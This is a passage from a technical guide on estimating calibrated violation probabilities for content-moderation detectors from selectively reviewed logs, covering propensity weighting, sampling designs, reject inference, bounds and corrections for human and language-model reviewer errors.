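Statisticians call the probability that an item reaches review its *review propensity*, and this calculation *inverse propensity weighting*.

The method also handles user reports, whatever people's reasons for making them, because the service knows which messages they reported. In the earlier example, users reported 50 of 100 violations and 90 of 900 harmless messages. A random 5% of the 860 unreported messages gives reviewers 43 to read, containing 2.5 violations on average. Counting each of those 20 times gives 50, and adding the 50 reported violations gives the true total of 100.

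The weak point is precision. Each violation in the audit moves the B estimate by two percentage points, and the number found depends on luck. The standard error is

0.8 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 40) = 0.028,

or 2.8 points, where 0.8 is the share of messages that A passed. About one audit in eight will find no violations at all and give an estimate of 10%. Even when reviewers find exactly two, a 95% interval runs from roughly 10% to 24%.

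A common summary of what weighting costs is Kish's *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (200 × 1² + 40 × 20²) = 1,000,000 / 16,200 ≈ 62

By this measure, the 240 reviews are worth about as much as a plain random sample of 62. This understates the audit's precision. A random sample of 62 would have a standard error of 4.4 points, but the audit's is smaller because reviewers saw every flagged message, which leaves no sampling error in that group. The formula uses only the weights, so it is best treated as a warning that an estimate may be imprecise.

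The chat service's actual audit rate is 1%, which would give it 8 of the 800 messages, each with a weight of 100. A single violation among them would add ten points to the estimate. A calibration map reduces this problem by pooling labels from the whole range of scores, but the service could also get a more precise estimate with the same budget by auditing some groups more heavily. If it reviewed 20% of the unflagged messages with high B scores, and fewer of the rest, it would expect 8 violations among 160 reviews, and the standard error at this score would fall to 1.4 points. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which has a model extract facts from police crash reports, uses a reference set built this way. It stratifies the set by the model's probability because cases in the middle of the range are scarce, and the set would otherwise contain too few of them to check.

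### Fitting a calibration map with weights

Weights enter the calibration methods easily. With weights, Platt scaling and beta calibration minimise

Σ wᵢ × log-lossᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (review propensity of item i).

Isotonic regression uses weighted averages rather than plain ones. If a block contains three flagged violations with a weight of 1 each and one audited harmless message with a weight of 20, its probability is 3/23, or 13%, instead of 75%.

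Most statistics packages accept weights, but many count a weight of 20 as 20 messages. At the B score above, such a package would report a standard error of 1.1 points, as if it had 1,000 labels. A safer way to estimate the standard error is to randomly resample the reviewed messages many times, keeping the flagged and audited groups separate, and refit the map each time.

Detector A's own map barely needs the weights, because whether a message is reviewed depends only on A's score. Kozodoi and colleagues similarly note that in lending, a logistic regression needs no correction if acceptance depended only on recorded features. This holds only if the fitted curve has the right shape. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship without weights is most accurate among flagged messages, where most of the labels are. Weighting makes it most accurate in ordinary traffic instead.

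### Estimated propensities

Many logs don't record review probabilities, but an analyst can estimate them by fitting a model that predicts from an item's features whether it was reviewed. The features must include everything that influenced the decision to review. Suppose the analyst estimates the review probability from B's score alone. At the high score, A sent 200 of 1,000 messages to review, so the estimated probability is 20% and each reviewed message gets a weight of 5. The 100 violations in those 200 reviews become 500 in 1,000, so the estimated violation rate is still 50%, and nothing in the output shows that the correction failed.

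Small propensities also make the weights sensitive to estimation error. If the true propensity is 1% but the estimate is 0.1%, an item gets a weight of 1,000 instead of 100. *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (van der Laan, Lin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by calibrating the weights themselves. The method uses isotonic regression to group items into blocks by estimated propensity, then replaces each estimate with the share of its block that was actually selected. If reviewers saw 10 of the 500 items in a block, each of the 10 gets a weight of 50. The paper is about treatment effects, but the same arithmetic applies to review logs.

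A cruder fix is to clip the weights at some maximum. In the B example, a cap of 10 gives

(100 + 2 × 10) / (200 + 40 × 10) = 120 / 600 = 20%.

Clipping the weights raises the effective sample size from 62 to 86 and lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.3 points, but the estimate is now six points too high on average. A cap of 1 gives the unweighted estimate, 42.5%. Clipping always moves the estimate towards the raw log's, so it makes sense only when a few very large weights would otherwise dominate the result.

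### Doubly robust correction

Weighting ignores everything the service knows about the messages that nobody reviewed. A *doubly robust* estimate uses that knowledge too. The analyst fits a model m(x) that predicts from an item's features x whether it is a violation, applies it to every item, and then uses the reviewed items to correct its mistakes. With π for the propensity and R equal to 1 for reviewed items, each item contributes

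m(x) + (R / π) × (Y − m(x)).

The estimate is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 50% violation rate for the 200 flagged messages but predicts 3% for the 800 unflagged ones, which is too low. Its predictions add up to 100 + 24 = 124 violations. In the audit of 40 unflagged messages, it predicted 1.2 violations and reviewers found 2. With the correct weight of 20, the correction is 0.8 × 20 = 16, which brings the total to 140. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 5% for unflagged messages, but the analyst has the wrong propensity and therefore the wrong weight. The model's errors in the audit average zero, so the correction also averages zero whatever the weight, and the total is again 140.

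The analyst can get a calibration map by regressing these contributions on the score. Some contributions fall outside the range 0 to 1. With the 3% model, an audited violation contributes 19.4 and an audited harmless message contributes −0.57. Many logistic regression programs reject such values. Isotonic regression accepts them, but the analyst may need to trim the result to lie between 0 and 1.

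When the service set the propensities itself, the weights are correct by design, so a bad model can only make the estimate less precise. A 2026 lecture at the NBER, an American economics research organisation, teaches social scientists this method of taking cheap machine measurements of everything, then removing their bias with a random validation sample.

Corrections that don't use the random sample have a poor record. Kozodoi and colleagues used data on accepted loans to predict how well a credit model would perform on all applicants, then checked the predictions against loans that the lender had approved at random. Both corrections they tried increased the typical error in the predicted Brier score, from 0.031 when they ignored the rejected applicants to 0.035 with reweighting and 0.051 with a doubly robust method. They had to adapt the doubly robust method because a lender never sees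 how a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Every kind of item needs a chance

All of these methods require every kind of item to have some chance of review. If messages reach a reviewer only by crossing A's threshold, unflagged messages have a propensity of zero, and their weight, 1/0, is undefined. An audit can also leave gaps, so it has to sample from messages that the service deletes automatically, languages that a detector doesn't support, and images that it can't score.

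Very small chances of being labeled are nearly as harmful to the correction as zero chances. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines 9,780 credit applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them. The bank accepted 63% of existing customers who applied but only 6.5% of new ones. One accepted applicant had such a low estimated chance of acceptance that their weight was 307, and the 4,000 labels had an effective sample size of 342 after weighting. Restricting the analysis to existing customers cut the largest weight to 50 but excluded the 3,872 new customers, who were the main reason for making the correction.

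The effective sample size can be misleading when propensities are this uneven. In one of Bücker's simulations, with two million cases, the true value was 96,000, but three random samples gave 88,000, 110,000 and 18,000. The estimate depends on whether a sample happens to contain a few cases with huge weights, and it is too high when those cases are missing.

### Pinterest's sampling design

A uniform audit wastes most of its reviews when violations are rare. Pinterest's measurement system, which Dobi and colleagues describe, draws a sample every day that leans towards posts that many people saw and that existing safety models consider risky. A post with C views and a risk score s gets the sampling weight

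w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

and its chance in each draw is its share of the total weight. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk count, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The floor ε is a small positive number that keeps every post eligible, however safe it looks. Posts without a score get a stand-in, such as the day's median.

A post with 10,000 views and a score of 0.02 has a sampling weight of about 200, while a post with 100 views and a score of 0.9 has a weight of about 90. The first is therefore about twice as likely to enter the sample. To estimate the share of views that go to violating posts, Pinterest divides each sampled post's views by its chance of selection, so the first post counts for 50 units and the second for 1.1. With these settings, the weight is about views times score, so the views cancel out and each sampled post counts in inverse proportion to its score.

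A language model labels each sampled post according to the written policy. The risk score only affects sampling and weighting, so a post with a higher score is more likely to be sampled but counts for less in the estimate. If the risk model gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but stays correct on average. Dobi and colleagues tested this on an artificial population by weakening the score in two steps. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, while the confidence intervals widened by 27% and then 63%. No sampling design can fix the language model's labeling errors.

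In production, adding the risk score to the sampling weights multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Increasing the score's influence, which γ controls, soon brings smaller gains and then wider confidence intervals. In the artificial population, where 0.5% of items were violations, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the number of labels. At γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because the sample almost never included low-scoring violations, and any it did include had a large effect on the estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

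The simulation sets the floor to one millionth, so a violation with a score near zero could count about a million times as much as one with a score of 1. A floor of 0.01 would limit that ratio to about 100, but more of the labels would go to harmless posts.

### From a prevalence sample to a calibration map

A sample like this can also calibrate a detector without extra labelling. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this with a weighted form of histogram binning. Pinterest groups a model's scores into buckets, uses the weighted sample to estimate how many views in each bucket went to content of a given category, and divides that estimate by the bucket's total views, which the logs record exactly.

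Sampling high scores more often also helps calibration. When Pinterest sampled by views alone, about 80% of the sample had scores below 0.1, and each higher bucket got around 2%, or fewer than 200 labels in a sample of 10,000. After it added the score to the sampling weights, every bucket had at least 7% of the sample. For rare categories, the system starts with many narrow buckets and merges neighbours until each has enough labels and positives.

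Pinterest uses the map to estimate how product experiments change what people see, and has compared it about 300 times with direct labelling by the language model. The map's 95% interval contained the direct estimate in 92% of the comparisons, which is close to the expected rate because the direct estimate also has sampling error. In an experiment that filtered out high-scoring posts in two categories, direct labelling found drops of 0.70 and 0.31 percentage points. The map gave drops of 1.03 and 0.49, overstating both effects by about half. Xu and colleagues also warn that one map for the whole platform can be wrong for parts of it, since the same score may mean something different for art than for home decoration.

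A team that copies this design should check which unit its probabilities describe. Pinterest's map gives the probability for a random view, but the chat service needs the probability for a random message. It should therefore weight each message by one over its chance of selection and leave views out of the weight.

### Random exceptions to automatic decisions

Automatic decisions also remove labels, and random exceptions can correct for this. Corbin and colleagues proposed such exceptions for their alerts against unnecessary laboratory tests. The system would withhold a small random share of the alerts, say 5%, so that those tests go ahead. Each of these results gets a weight of 20. Tests that would never have triggered an alert get a weight of 1.

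They simulated this on Stanford hospital records, with 10,000 results for each of three tests. The weighted AUROC matched the true value at every alert threshold and at every withholding rate from 99% down to 1%, though it became noisier as the rate fell. They checked only AUROC on the hospital records. In separate artificial data, weighting also restored the calibration plots, even where the chance of a label depended on the label itself. But they had chosen the selection probabilities for that data and could use them directly, which an analyst with a real log of user reports can't do.

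Some doctors will ignore an alert and order the test anyway. Corbin and colleagues treat those results as missing because the doctors may have reasons that the records don't contain. Using the results would therefore bring back the bias that the random exceptions remove.

If the chat service deletes every message that classifier A scores at 0.98 or more, it could send a random 5% of the deletions to reviewers and weight each verdict by 20. The calculation should exclude verdicts from appeals unless the message was also in the random 5%. The messages can stay hidden while reviewers decide, so the sampling only adds review time.

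### Old logs with no random slice

A service that kept its old messages can still draw an audit sample from them and have reviewers judge the sample now. The methods below are for logs where that is impossible, perhaps because privacy rules required the service to delete everything it didn't act on.

Past threshold changes can sometimes supply missing labels. If A's threshold was 0.60 for a month before the service raised it to 0.80, that month has labels for scores between 0.60 and 0.80, which now go unreviewed. Those labels are valid as long as the traffic hasn't changed since. Differences between moderators can also help. If some moderators escalate far more messages than others, their labels show part of what the others missed, but only if both groups received the same mix of messages. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*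 (2026) mentions an evaluation method that uses differences between human decision-makers instead of filling in every missing outcome.

**Partial verification.** Medical statisticians have worked on this problem the longest, and Schubert and colleagues trace that work to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) compares several corrections on data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom went on to have the invasive test that settles the diagnosis.

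| Scan | Disease | No disease | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among verified patients, the scan caught 195 of 200 cases, or 97.5%. Begg and Greenes assume that unverified patients have the disease as often as verified patients with the same scan result. That implies about 650 cases among patients with positive scans and 144 among those with negative scans, so the scan caught only 82% of cases.

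This correction doesn't change calibration. It assumes that verified and unverified patients with a positive scan are equally likely to have the disease, so the probability of disease after a positive scan stays at 195/427, or 46%. Arifin and Yusof also fit a model that lets verification depend on the disease itself, which gives a probability of 66% and estimates that the scan catches 71% of cases. The model implies that about half of the unverified patients were ill, compared with 42% of the verified ones, which would be strange if doctors refer the patients who worry them most. The data can't show whether 46% or 66% is closer to the truth.

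Lenders face a version of this problem and address it with **reject inference**, which means guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues could test such guesses on their randomly approved loans. The table shows how models trained with each method performed on those loans, where a lower Brier score is better.

| Method | Treatment of rejected applicants | Brier score | AUROC |
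|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | none | 0.182 | 0.798 |
| Label all as bad | assumes every one would default | 0.235 | 0.668 |
| Reweighting | gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them | 0.184 | 0.804 |
| Two-step Heckman | models acceptance and default together | 0.183 | 0.803 |
| Parceling | assigns labels within score bands at an assumed default rate | 0.180 | 0.804 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | labels only the clearest cases | 0.176 | 0.817 |

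The researchers developed the last method themselves, and even its gain is modest. Labelling every rejected applicant as bad is like counting every unreviewed message as harmless. That labelling did worse than predicting a 66% default rate for everyone, which would have scored 0.224. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reviewed the earlier studies of augmentation, a simple form of reject inference, and found no significant improvement in any of them.

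Each method relies on an unverified assumption. Reweighting assumes that the recorded features explain every rejection. Parceling requires the analyst to choose how much riskier the rejected applicants are in each band, or, in moderation, how much safer the unflagged messages are. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out that when rejection depends on unrecorded factors, the inference depends entirely on expert judgment and nobody can test it.

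**Selection models.** The Heckman method in the table uses one equation for whether an item gets a label and another for what the label is, and allows their unexplained parts to be correlated. In practice it needs a variable that affects review but is unrelated to whether the message is a violation. The number of reviewers on shift might qualify. The method also assumes that the unexplained parts follow a particular distribution, usually the normal. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, it beat their own method only when staff overrode more than 20% of the automatic decisions for a reason hidden from the model, and it did badly when decisions followed the score alone.

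Another approach needs a *shadow variable*, which predicts the label but has no influence on review once the label and the other features are known. Bücker shows that the estimates can be very imprecise when the variable barely predicts the label. An earlier analysis of the German bank's data, which Bücker co-wrote, used the number of months at the applicant's current address. This had no visible effect on acceptance, as required, but it hardly predicted default. The analysis estimated that good applicants had 939 times the odds of acceptance of otherwise similar bad ones, but Bücker's 95% range for that figure runs from 1.6 to about 630,000.

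No other recorded feature would have worked as a shadow variable. Bücker proves that if a lender's score makes the best use of the available features to predict default, any feature that helps the prediction also influences acceptance. The same reasoning should apply to messages that a well-trained detector flagged, so a shadow variable would have to be something the detector couldn't use, such as what the account did a month later.

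**Positive and unlabelled data.** Some logs contain only confirmed violations, such as a list of removals, and no record of which other messages reviewers saw and cleared. Learning from *positive and unlabelled* data starts from the fact that a message appears on the list only if it is a violation and someone caught it. If every violation has the same chance c of being caught, then

P(on the list | s) = c × P(Y = 1 | s),

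and dividing by c gives the probability of a violation. If 5% of the messages at some score are on the list and c is 0.5, the answer is 10%.

Estimating c is difficult. One common approach assumes that all the highest-scoring messages are violations, so that the share of them on the list equals c. If only 80% of them are violations, the analyst will estimate c at 0.4 instead of 0.5 and get 12.5% instead of 10%. The assumption that c is constant is even more doubtful. Reddit's moderators removed pornography and bigotry much more reliably than misogyny, so one value of c would understate the risk for some kinds of content and overstate it for others.

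### When the answer should be a range

An analyst who can't defend any of these assumptions can still calculate the range of probabilities consistent with the log. Of the 1,000 messages with a high B score, reviewers confirmed 100 as violations and cleared 100, and the other 800 are unknown. The share of violations is therefore between 10%, if none of the 800 is a violation, and 90%, if all of them are. These limits, which economists call *Manski bounds* after Charles Manski, require only that the verdicts are correct.

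Mild assumptions narrow the range a lot. If unflagged messages are no more likely to be violations than flagged ones, the upper limit falls from 90% to 50%. If violations were also at least twice as likely as harmless messages to reach review, the log-odds formula from the previous section lowers the limit to 33%. The true value of 14% lies inside all of these ranges. Medical statisticians do the same when they don't know how strongly disease affects the chance of verification. Arifin and Yusof describe a method that takes a range for the size of this effect and returns upper and lower limits for a test's accuracy.

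Bücker applies this idea to the bank's credit model, using only existing customers. Nine of its coefficients looked statistically significant among accepted applicants. Bücker allowed good applicants to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad ones with the same recorded features. The 95% range then excluded zero for only one coefficient, the one for the lowest class of credit-bureau rating.

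There are also bounds for a model's overall error. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) reweight the data for the causes of selection that an analyst can observe in the full population and assume the worst about the others. If the error measure is the Brier score, this gives an upper bound on the error of a set of probabilities across all traffic. But the method requires every kind of item to appear among the labelled ones, so it doesn't work when a hard threshold kept some kinds of item from being labelled.

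A range is often enough to act on. With the costs used earlier, the chat service blocks any message with at least a 5% probability of being a violation. The range for messages with high B scores is 10% to 90%, all above that threshold, so the service should block them even without a more precise estimate. For the low B score, reviewers saw 100 of the 100,000 messages and confirmed 40 violations. Even if unflagged messages are no riskier than flagged ones, the range is 0.04% to 40%, which is too wide to determine whether to block all of these messages or none. A random audit of 3,000 of the unflagged messages would find about three violations and lower the upper limit to roughly 0.3%.

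## What if the reviewers, human or model, are wrong?

Random sampling removes the bias of a filtered log, but it doesn't correct wrong verdicts. The audit of 3,000 unflagged messages with low B scores contains about three violations. If reviewers mark 90% of violations and 1% of harmless messages as violating, they will mark, on average, 2.7 of the three violations and 30 harmless messages. The audit then gives a violation rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true 0.1%.

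So a map fitted to review labels estimates the probability that a reviewer would mark an item as violating, which can be far from the probability that it is a violation. Let r be the reviewers' *recall*, the share of true violations they mark, and f their *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items they mark. If a share p of the items at some score are violations, reviewers mark r × p of all items correctly and f × (1 − p) wrongly:

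p_observed = r·p + f·(1 − p)

The right-hand side equals f + (r − f)·p, so the true probability is

p = (p_observed − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the first formula gives:

| True probability | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 9.1% | 20% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share marked as violating | 1.1% | 1.9% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 18.8% | 72.2% |

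How much reviewer errors matter depends on how the service uses the probability. It blocks messages at 5%, where the calibrated probability is only half a percentage point too high, so few blocking decisions change. The errors matter more if the service estimates how many violations it lets through. For 200,000 passed messages with a true average probability of 0.1%, the map predicts about 2,200 violations instead of 200.

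The observed share can't fall below f or rise above r, apart from sampling error. Platt scaling has no such floor or ceiling, so fitting it to these labels distorts the rest of the curve. An analyst who knows r and f can instead fit r·q + f·(1 − q) to the labels, where q is the Platt curve, and use q as the probability. This also avoids the negative probabilities that the correction formula can give, such as −0.2% when reviewers mark 8 of 1,000 messages in a bin and f is 1%.

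### Why false positives matter most when violations are rare

Pinterest's measurement system has a language model label its samples, and Dobi and colleagues worked out how the model's mistakes affect the measured violation rate. The relative error is about

f/p − (1 − r + f).

If 0.1% of items are violations, and reviewers catch 90% of them but wrongly flag 0.1% of the other items, the measured rate is 90% too high. If reviewers catch only half the violations, it is still 50% too high. As violations get rarer, the error from false positives grows without limit relative to the true rate, while missed violations can never subtract more than 100% of it. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts for few false positives, subject to a minimum recall.

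Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when the estimated f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human verdicts approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. With an f of 1%, the chat service would have to correct every reading below about 10%, which covers nearly all of its traffic.

Correcting everything by default can add error, because f is itself an estimate. If reviewers wrongly mark 10 of 1,000 harmless messages, the standard error of f is 0.31 percentage points, and dividing by r − f raises it to 0.35 points. That is more than three times the 0.1% the service wants to measure. Reducing the error to 0.05 points would take about 50,000 messages known to be harmless.

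Reviewing the positive verdicts again usually takes less work as a way to lower f. In 100,000 messages with 100 violations, the first reviewers mark 90 violations and 999 harmless messages. If second reviewers make the same kinds of mistakes independently, they confirm 81 of the violations and 10 of the harmless messages. This takes about 1,100 extra reviews and gives a measured rate of 0.09%, close to the true 0.1%. However, the second reviewers may repeat the first reviewers' mistakes on the same messages, in which case f falls by less.

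### Error rates that vary

Using a single r and a single f for all messages is a strong assumption. At Pinterest, policy specialists who check the model's false positives mostly find borderline material. Suppose that 90% of harmless messages are plainly harmless and reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of them, while the other 10% are borderline and reviewers wrongly mark 9.1% of those. The average f is still 1%. Suppose also that at a score where all the harmless messages are borderline, reviewers mark 11% of messages as violating. The correction with f = 1% gives a true probability of 11.2%, but with the right f of 9.1% it gives 2.3%. Using the average f would therefore lead the service to block these messages.

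Error rates also differ between reviewers. Dobi and colleagues compared several kinds of reviewer with a single trained human on a *gold set*, which is a set of items labeled by policy specialists. In one policy area, a majority vote of three humans had recall 3.3 points higher than the single human's and a false positive rate 1.9 points lower. The recall of individual language models ranged from 14 points below the human's to 4 points above it. Switching to a different model reviewer may therefore change r more than any realistic change in the traffic.

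The chat service's log mixes human and model verdicts. If the model reviews most flagged messages and people review the random sample, a difference in how the two judge messages will look like a difference between flagged and unflagged traffic. Assigning reviewers at random within each route prevents this.

Even when the pattern of reviewers' errors is unknown, it may be possible to bound a detector's true precision. Suppose a detector flags 2% of messages and reviewers confirm half of the flags. If reviewers never mark harmless messages but miss violations amounting to 0.2% of all traffic, the detector's true precision is between 50% and 60%, depending on how many of the missed violations it flagged. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derived similar bounds for criminal justice, where risk tools predict reoffending but the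 data record only rearrests. They found that small label biases that differ between racial groups were enough to put conclusions about a tool's fairness in doubt. Comparing one detector's calibration across languages has the same weakness if reviewers miss more violations in some languages than in others.

### Reviewers who see the score

Review tools often show reviewers why an item is in the queue, which can influence their verdict. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations, with five workers per excerpt. The majority vote included 40% of GPT-4's labels when annotators worked without suggestions, and 81 to 87% when they saw those labels first.

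The assisted labels then made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average F1 score was 0.79 against labels made with its own suggestions and 0.47 against unassisted labels. When the suggestions were displayed most prominently, all five annotators chose 38% of GPT-4's labels, up from 8%, so a team that judged its labels by agreement between annotators would have seen an improvement. The task was subjective and the annotators weren't specialists, so trained moderators may be harder to sway.

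Suppose 60% of the messages that classifier A scores at 0.95 are violations. Reviewers who don't see the score mark 90% of the violations and 5% of the other messages, so they mark 56% of the messages overall. If reviewers see the score and half the time mark a message just because its score is high, they mark 95% of the violations and 52.5% of the other messages, or 78% overall. A calibration map fitted to these labels overstates the risk by 18 points, and A's raw score looks closer to calibrated than it is.

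The effort of disagreeing also affects reviewers' decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correction, and paying them for accuracy had no consistent effect. A moderation tool that requires a written reason for overturning a flag, but not for upholding it, probably raises f in the same way.

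Model reviewers can also be swayed by earlier grades. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to grade fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a low earlier grade in the prompt. Seven graded lower when the prompt included it. On industry data with human labels, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of corrections and flipped about 10% of correct verdicts. Neither a warning to ignore the earlier grade nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall effect on the grades, so it is safer to leave detector scores and earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

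### Blind spots that the reviewer and the detector share

Hiding the detector's score from reviewers doesn't help if they would have made the same mistake anyway. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors of a small, fast grading model from another company, a setup close to a cheap detector reviewed by a larger model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. Switching to a better reviewer may therefore leave fewer errors but make them harder to find.

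Suppose 50 of 1,000 low-scoring messages are violations, and 30 of those are threats in coded language that neither the detector nor the model reviewer recognises. Calibrating on the review labels then gives these messages a 2% probability of being violations instead of 5%. More model verdicts will narrow the confidence interval around 2%.

Adding different models to the panel helps less than the number of votes suggests. If the errors of N reviewers have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth roughly

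N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

independent reviewers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten models, which makes them worth about 3.5. For the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and the panel was worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

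Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a system can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if it treats reviewers' votes as independent when they share a bias. If a violation is nine times as likely as a harmless item to get a "violating" vote, three such votes, treated as independent, multiply the odds of a violation by 729. But if a shared bias would have produced all three votes whether or not the item was a violation, the odds shouldn't change. Asking more reviewers whether the existing label is right may never show whether the votes reflect a violation or a shared bias. Asking for a new label from scratch can, if the answers would tend to differ between the two cases.

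### What blind review and gold sets can detect

In blind double review, a second reviewer judges a random sample of reviewed items without seeing the score, the first verdict or how the item came to be reviewed. Disagreements reveal careless mistakes, and plotting them against the score shows whether they cluster near the policy line. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) suggests measuring anchoring with a randomised test in which one group of reviewers sees the previous verdict and another doesn't. The same test can be run with detector scores in place of verdicts. Where an experiment isn't possible, the paper proposes comparing how two groups' verdicts changed after the review process changed for only one of them.

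High agreement between reviewers is weak evidence of accuracy when violations are rare. Suppose 2% of messages are violations, and each reviewer flags 90% of violations (r = 0.9) and 1% of other messages (f = 0.01). If their mistakes are independent, two reviewers agree on 97.7% of messages, yet 35% of each reviewer's positive verdicts are wrong. Blind review also can't reveal a mistake that both reviewers make.

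Finding shared mistakes takes a gold set, and the source of its items matters as much as who labels them. A set built from old appeals and disputed flags contains none of the coded threats that the detector and the model reviewer both missed. Dobi and colleagues draw validation items with the same sampling design as the main measurement and apply the same weights, so that r and f describe the traffic they want to measure. A calibration map needs more than these two averages, so the specialists should label enough items in each score band to show whether r and f change with the score, including items that the detectors and the model reviewer all considered harmless.

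### Is disagreement an error?

All of this assumes that each item has a correct label. *Venire* (Koshy, 2024) reports that moderators disagree with one another at "modest, but concerning rates" and describes a tool that predicts such cases from moderation logs and sends them to a panel. If the written policy settles the question, one of the moderators is wrong and the panel can find out which. The other view is that people really differ about what counts as an insult, and that we should predict the share who would call a comment insulting.

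The two views can give very different probabilities for the same votes. Suppose three of five reviewers mark a message as violating. The probability of a violation is 60% on the second view. On the first, with r = 0.8, f = 0.2 and independent mistakes, the votes multiply the odds of a violation by 4. If 2% of messages are violations, the probability on this view is 7.5%.

If the target is the share of reviewers who would mark an item, calibration needs no correction for r and f, because a randomly chosen reviewer's verdict is an unbiased measurement of that share. Majority votes would distort it. When 60% of reviewers would mark an item, a majority of five will mark it 68% of the time.

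*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, October 2026) audits a cheap commercial model on 142,658 news comments from the Civil Comments dataset, using the share of people who called each comment toxic as the target. Where the model gave a toxicity probability of 0.97, on average only 49% of people had called the comment toxic. On a natural sample of comments, the ECE against these shares was 0.33, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.13.

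The remaining ECE of 0.13 is surprisingly large. Isotonic regression matches the average label in each of its blocks, so with this much data it should leave almost no ECE on traffic like what it was fitted to. One possible reason is that most of the full dataset came from a sample with extra contested comments. If Yadav fitted the map to that mixture, the map would be wrong for natural traffic even if the model's scores were usable.

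Yadav also points out that treating the share as a probability of harm is a choice. A comment that splits the raters evenly doesn't have a 50% chance of being objectively toxic. The costs in the blocking rule then become averages over the people whose judgments the share represents.

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues tested how little is needed to predict these shares with an existing model in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, a November 2026 study of cyberbullying on Instagram. Five people had graded each comment as mild, moderate or severe, or as not cyberbullying. Of the 9,553 comments studied, all of which a majority had called cyberbullying, only 4.1% got the same severity grade from all five. The figure therefore measures disagreement about severity and is weak evidence of how often people disagree on a yes-or-no verdict.

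| Treatment of the model | Brier score against the annotators' shares |
|---|---|
| none, trained on the most common grade | 0.294 |
| temperature scaling | 0.182 |
| larger map fitted to the most common grade | 0.164 |
| the same map fitted to the shares | 0.144 |
| retraining on the shares, then calibrating | 0.137 |

Even a perfect prediction would score about 0.069, because five people are a small sample of opinion. Calibration achieved most of the possible improvement, and retraining added little. On two other datasets, fitting a larger map to the shares did no better than temperature scaling.

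Bisharat and colleagues needed only one grade per comment to fit the map. The Brier score was 0.146 whether they used one grade or all five. A service that only wants a calibration map should therefore spend its budget on reviewing more items instead of getting more verdicts per item, apart from the repeat reviews it needs for quality checks.

A calibrated probability doesn't identify which comments people will disagree about. The model's uncertainty predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. Yadav also found no correlation between confidence and disagreement, but confidence was a better guide than disagreement to which automatic decisions to escalate to limit costs. In the cyberbullying study, too, knowing the true disagreement didn't improve the choice of which 30% of comments to send to people.

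The share also depends on who the reviewers are. In a dataset of ironic posts, the majority verdicts of men and women differed on 26% of items. Training on the pooled shares improved predictions for both groups, but the model remained worse at predicting women's judgments than men's, by the same margin as before. A service that adopts this view has to specify whose judgments it wants to predict and recruit reviewers accordingly.

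### Estimating errors from repeated verdicts

If an item does have a correct label, repeated verdicts can help estimate r and f without a gold set. In a *latent class model*, the true label is unknown, and we estimate the violation rate and error rates that best explain the pattern of votes. For example, if most items get either one or nine positive votes out of ten, the natural explanation is that there are two groups of items and the reviewer errs about 10% of the time.

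*Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARA, an early large deployment of this idea at Facebook. CLARA estimated the violation rate, each reviewer's error rates and the probability of each possible label for an item, and requested another review only if the label was still too uncertain. This saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting.

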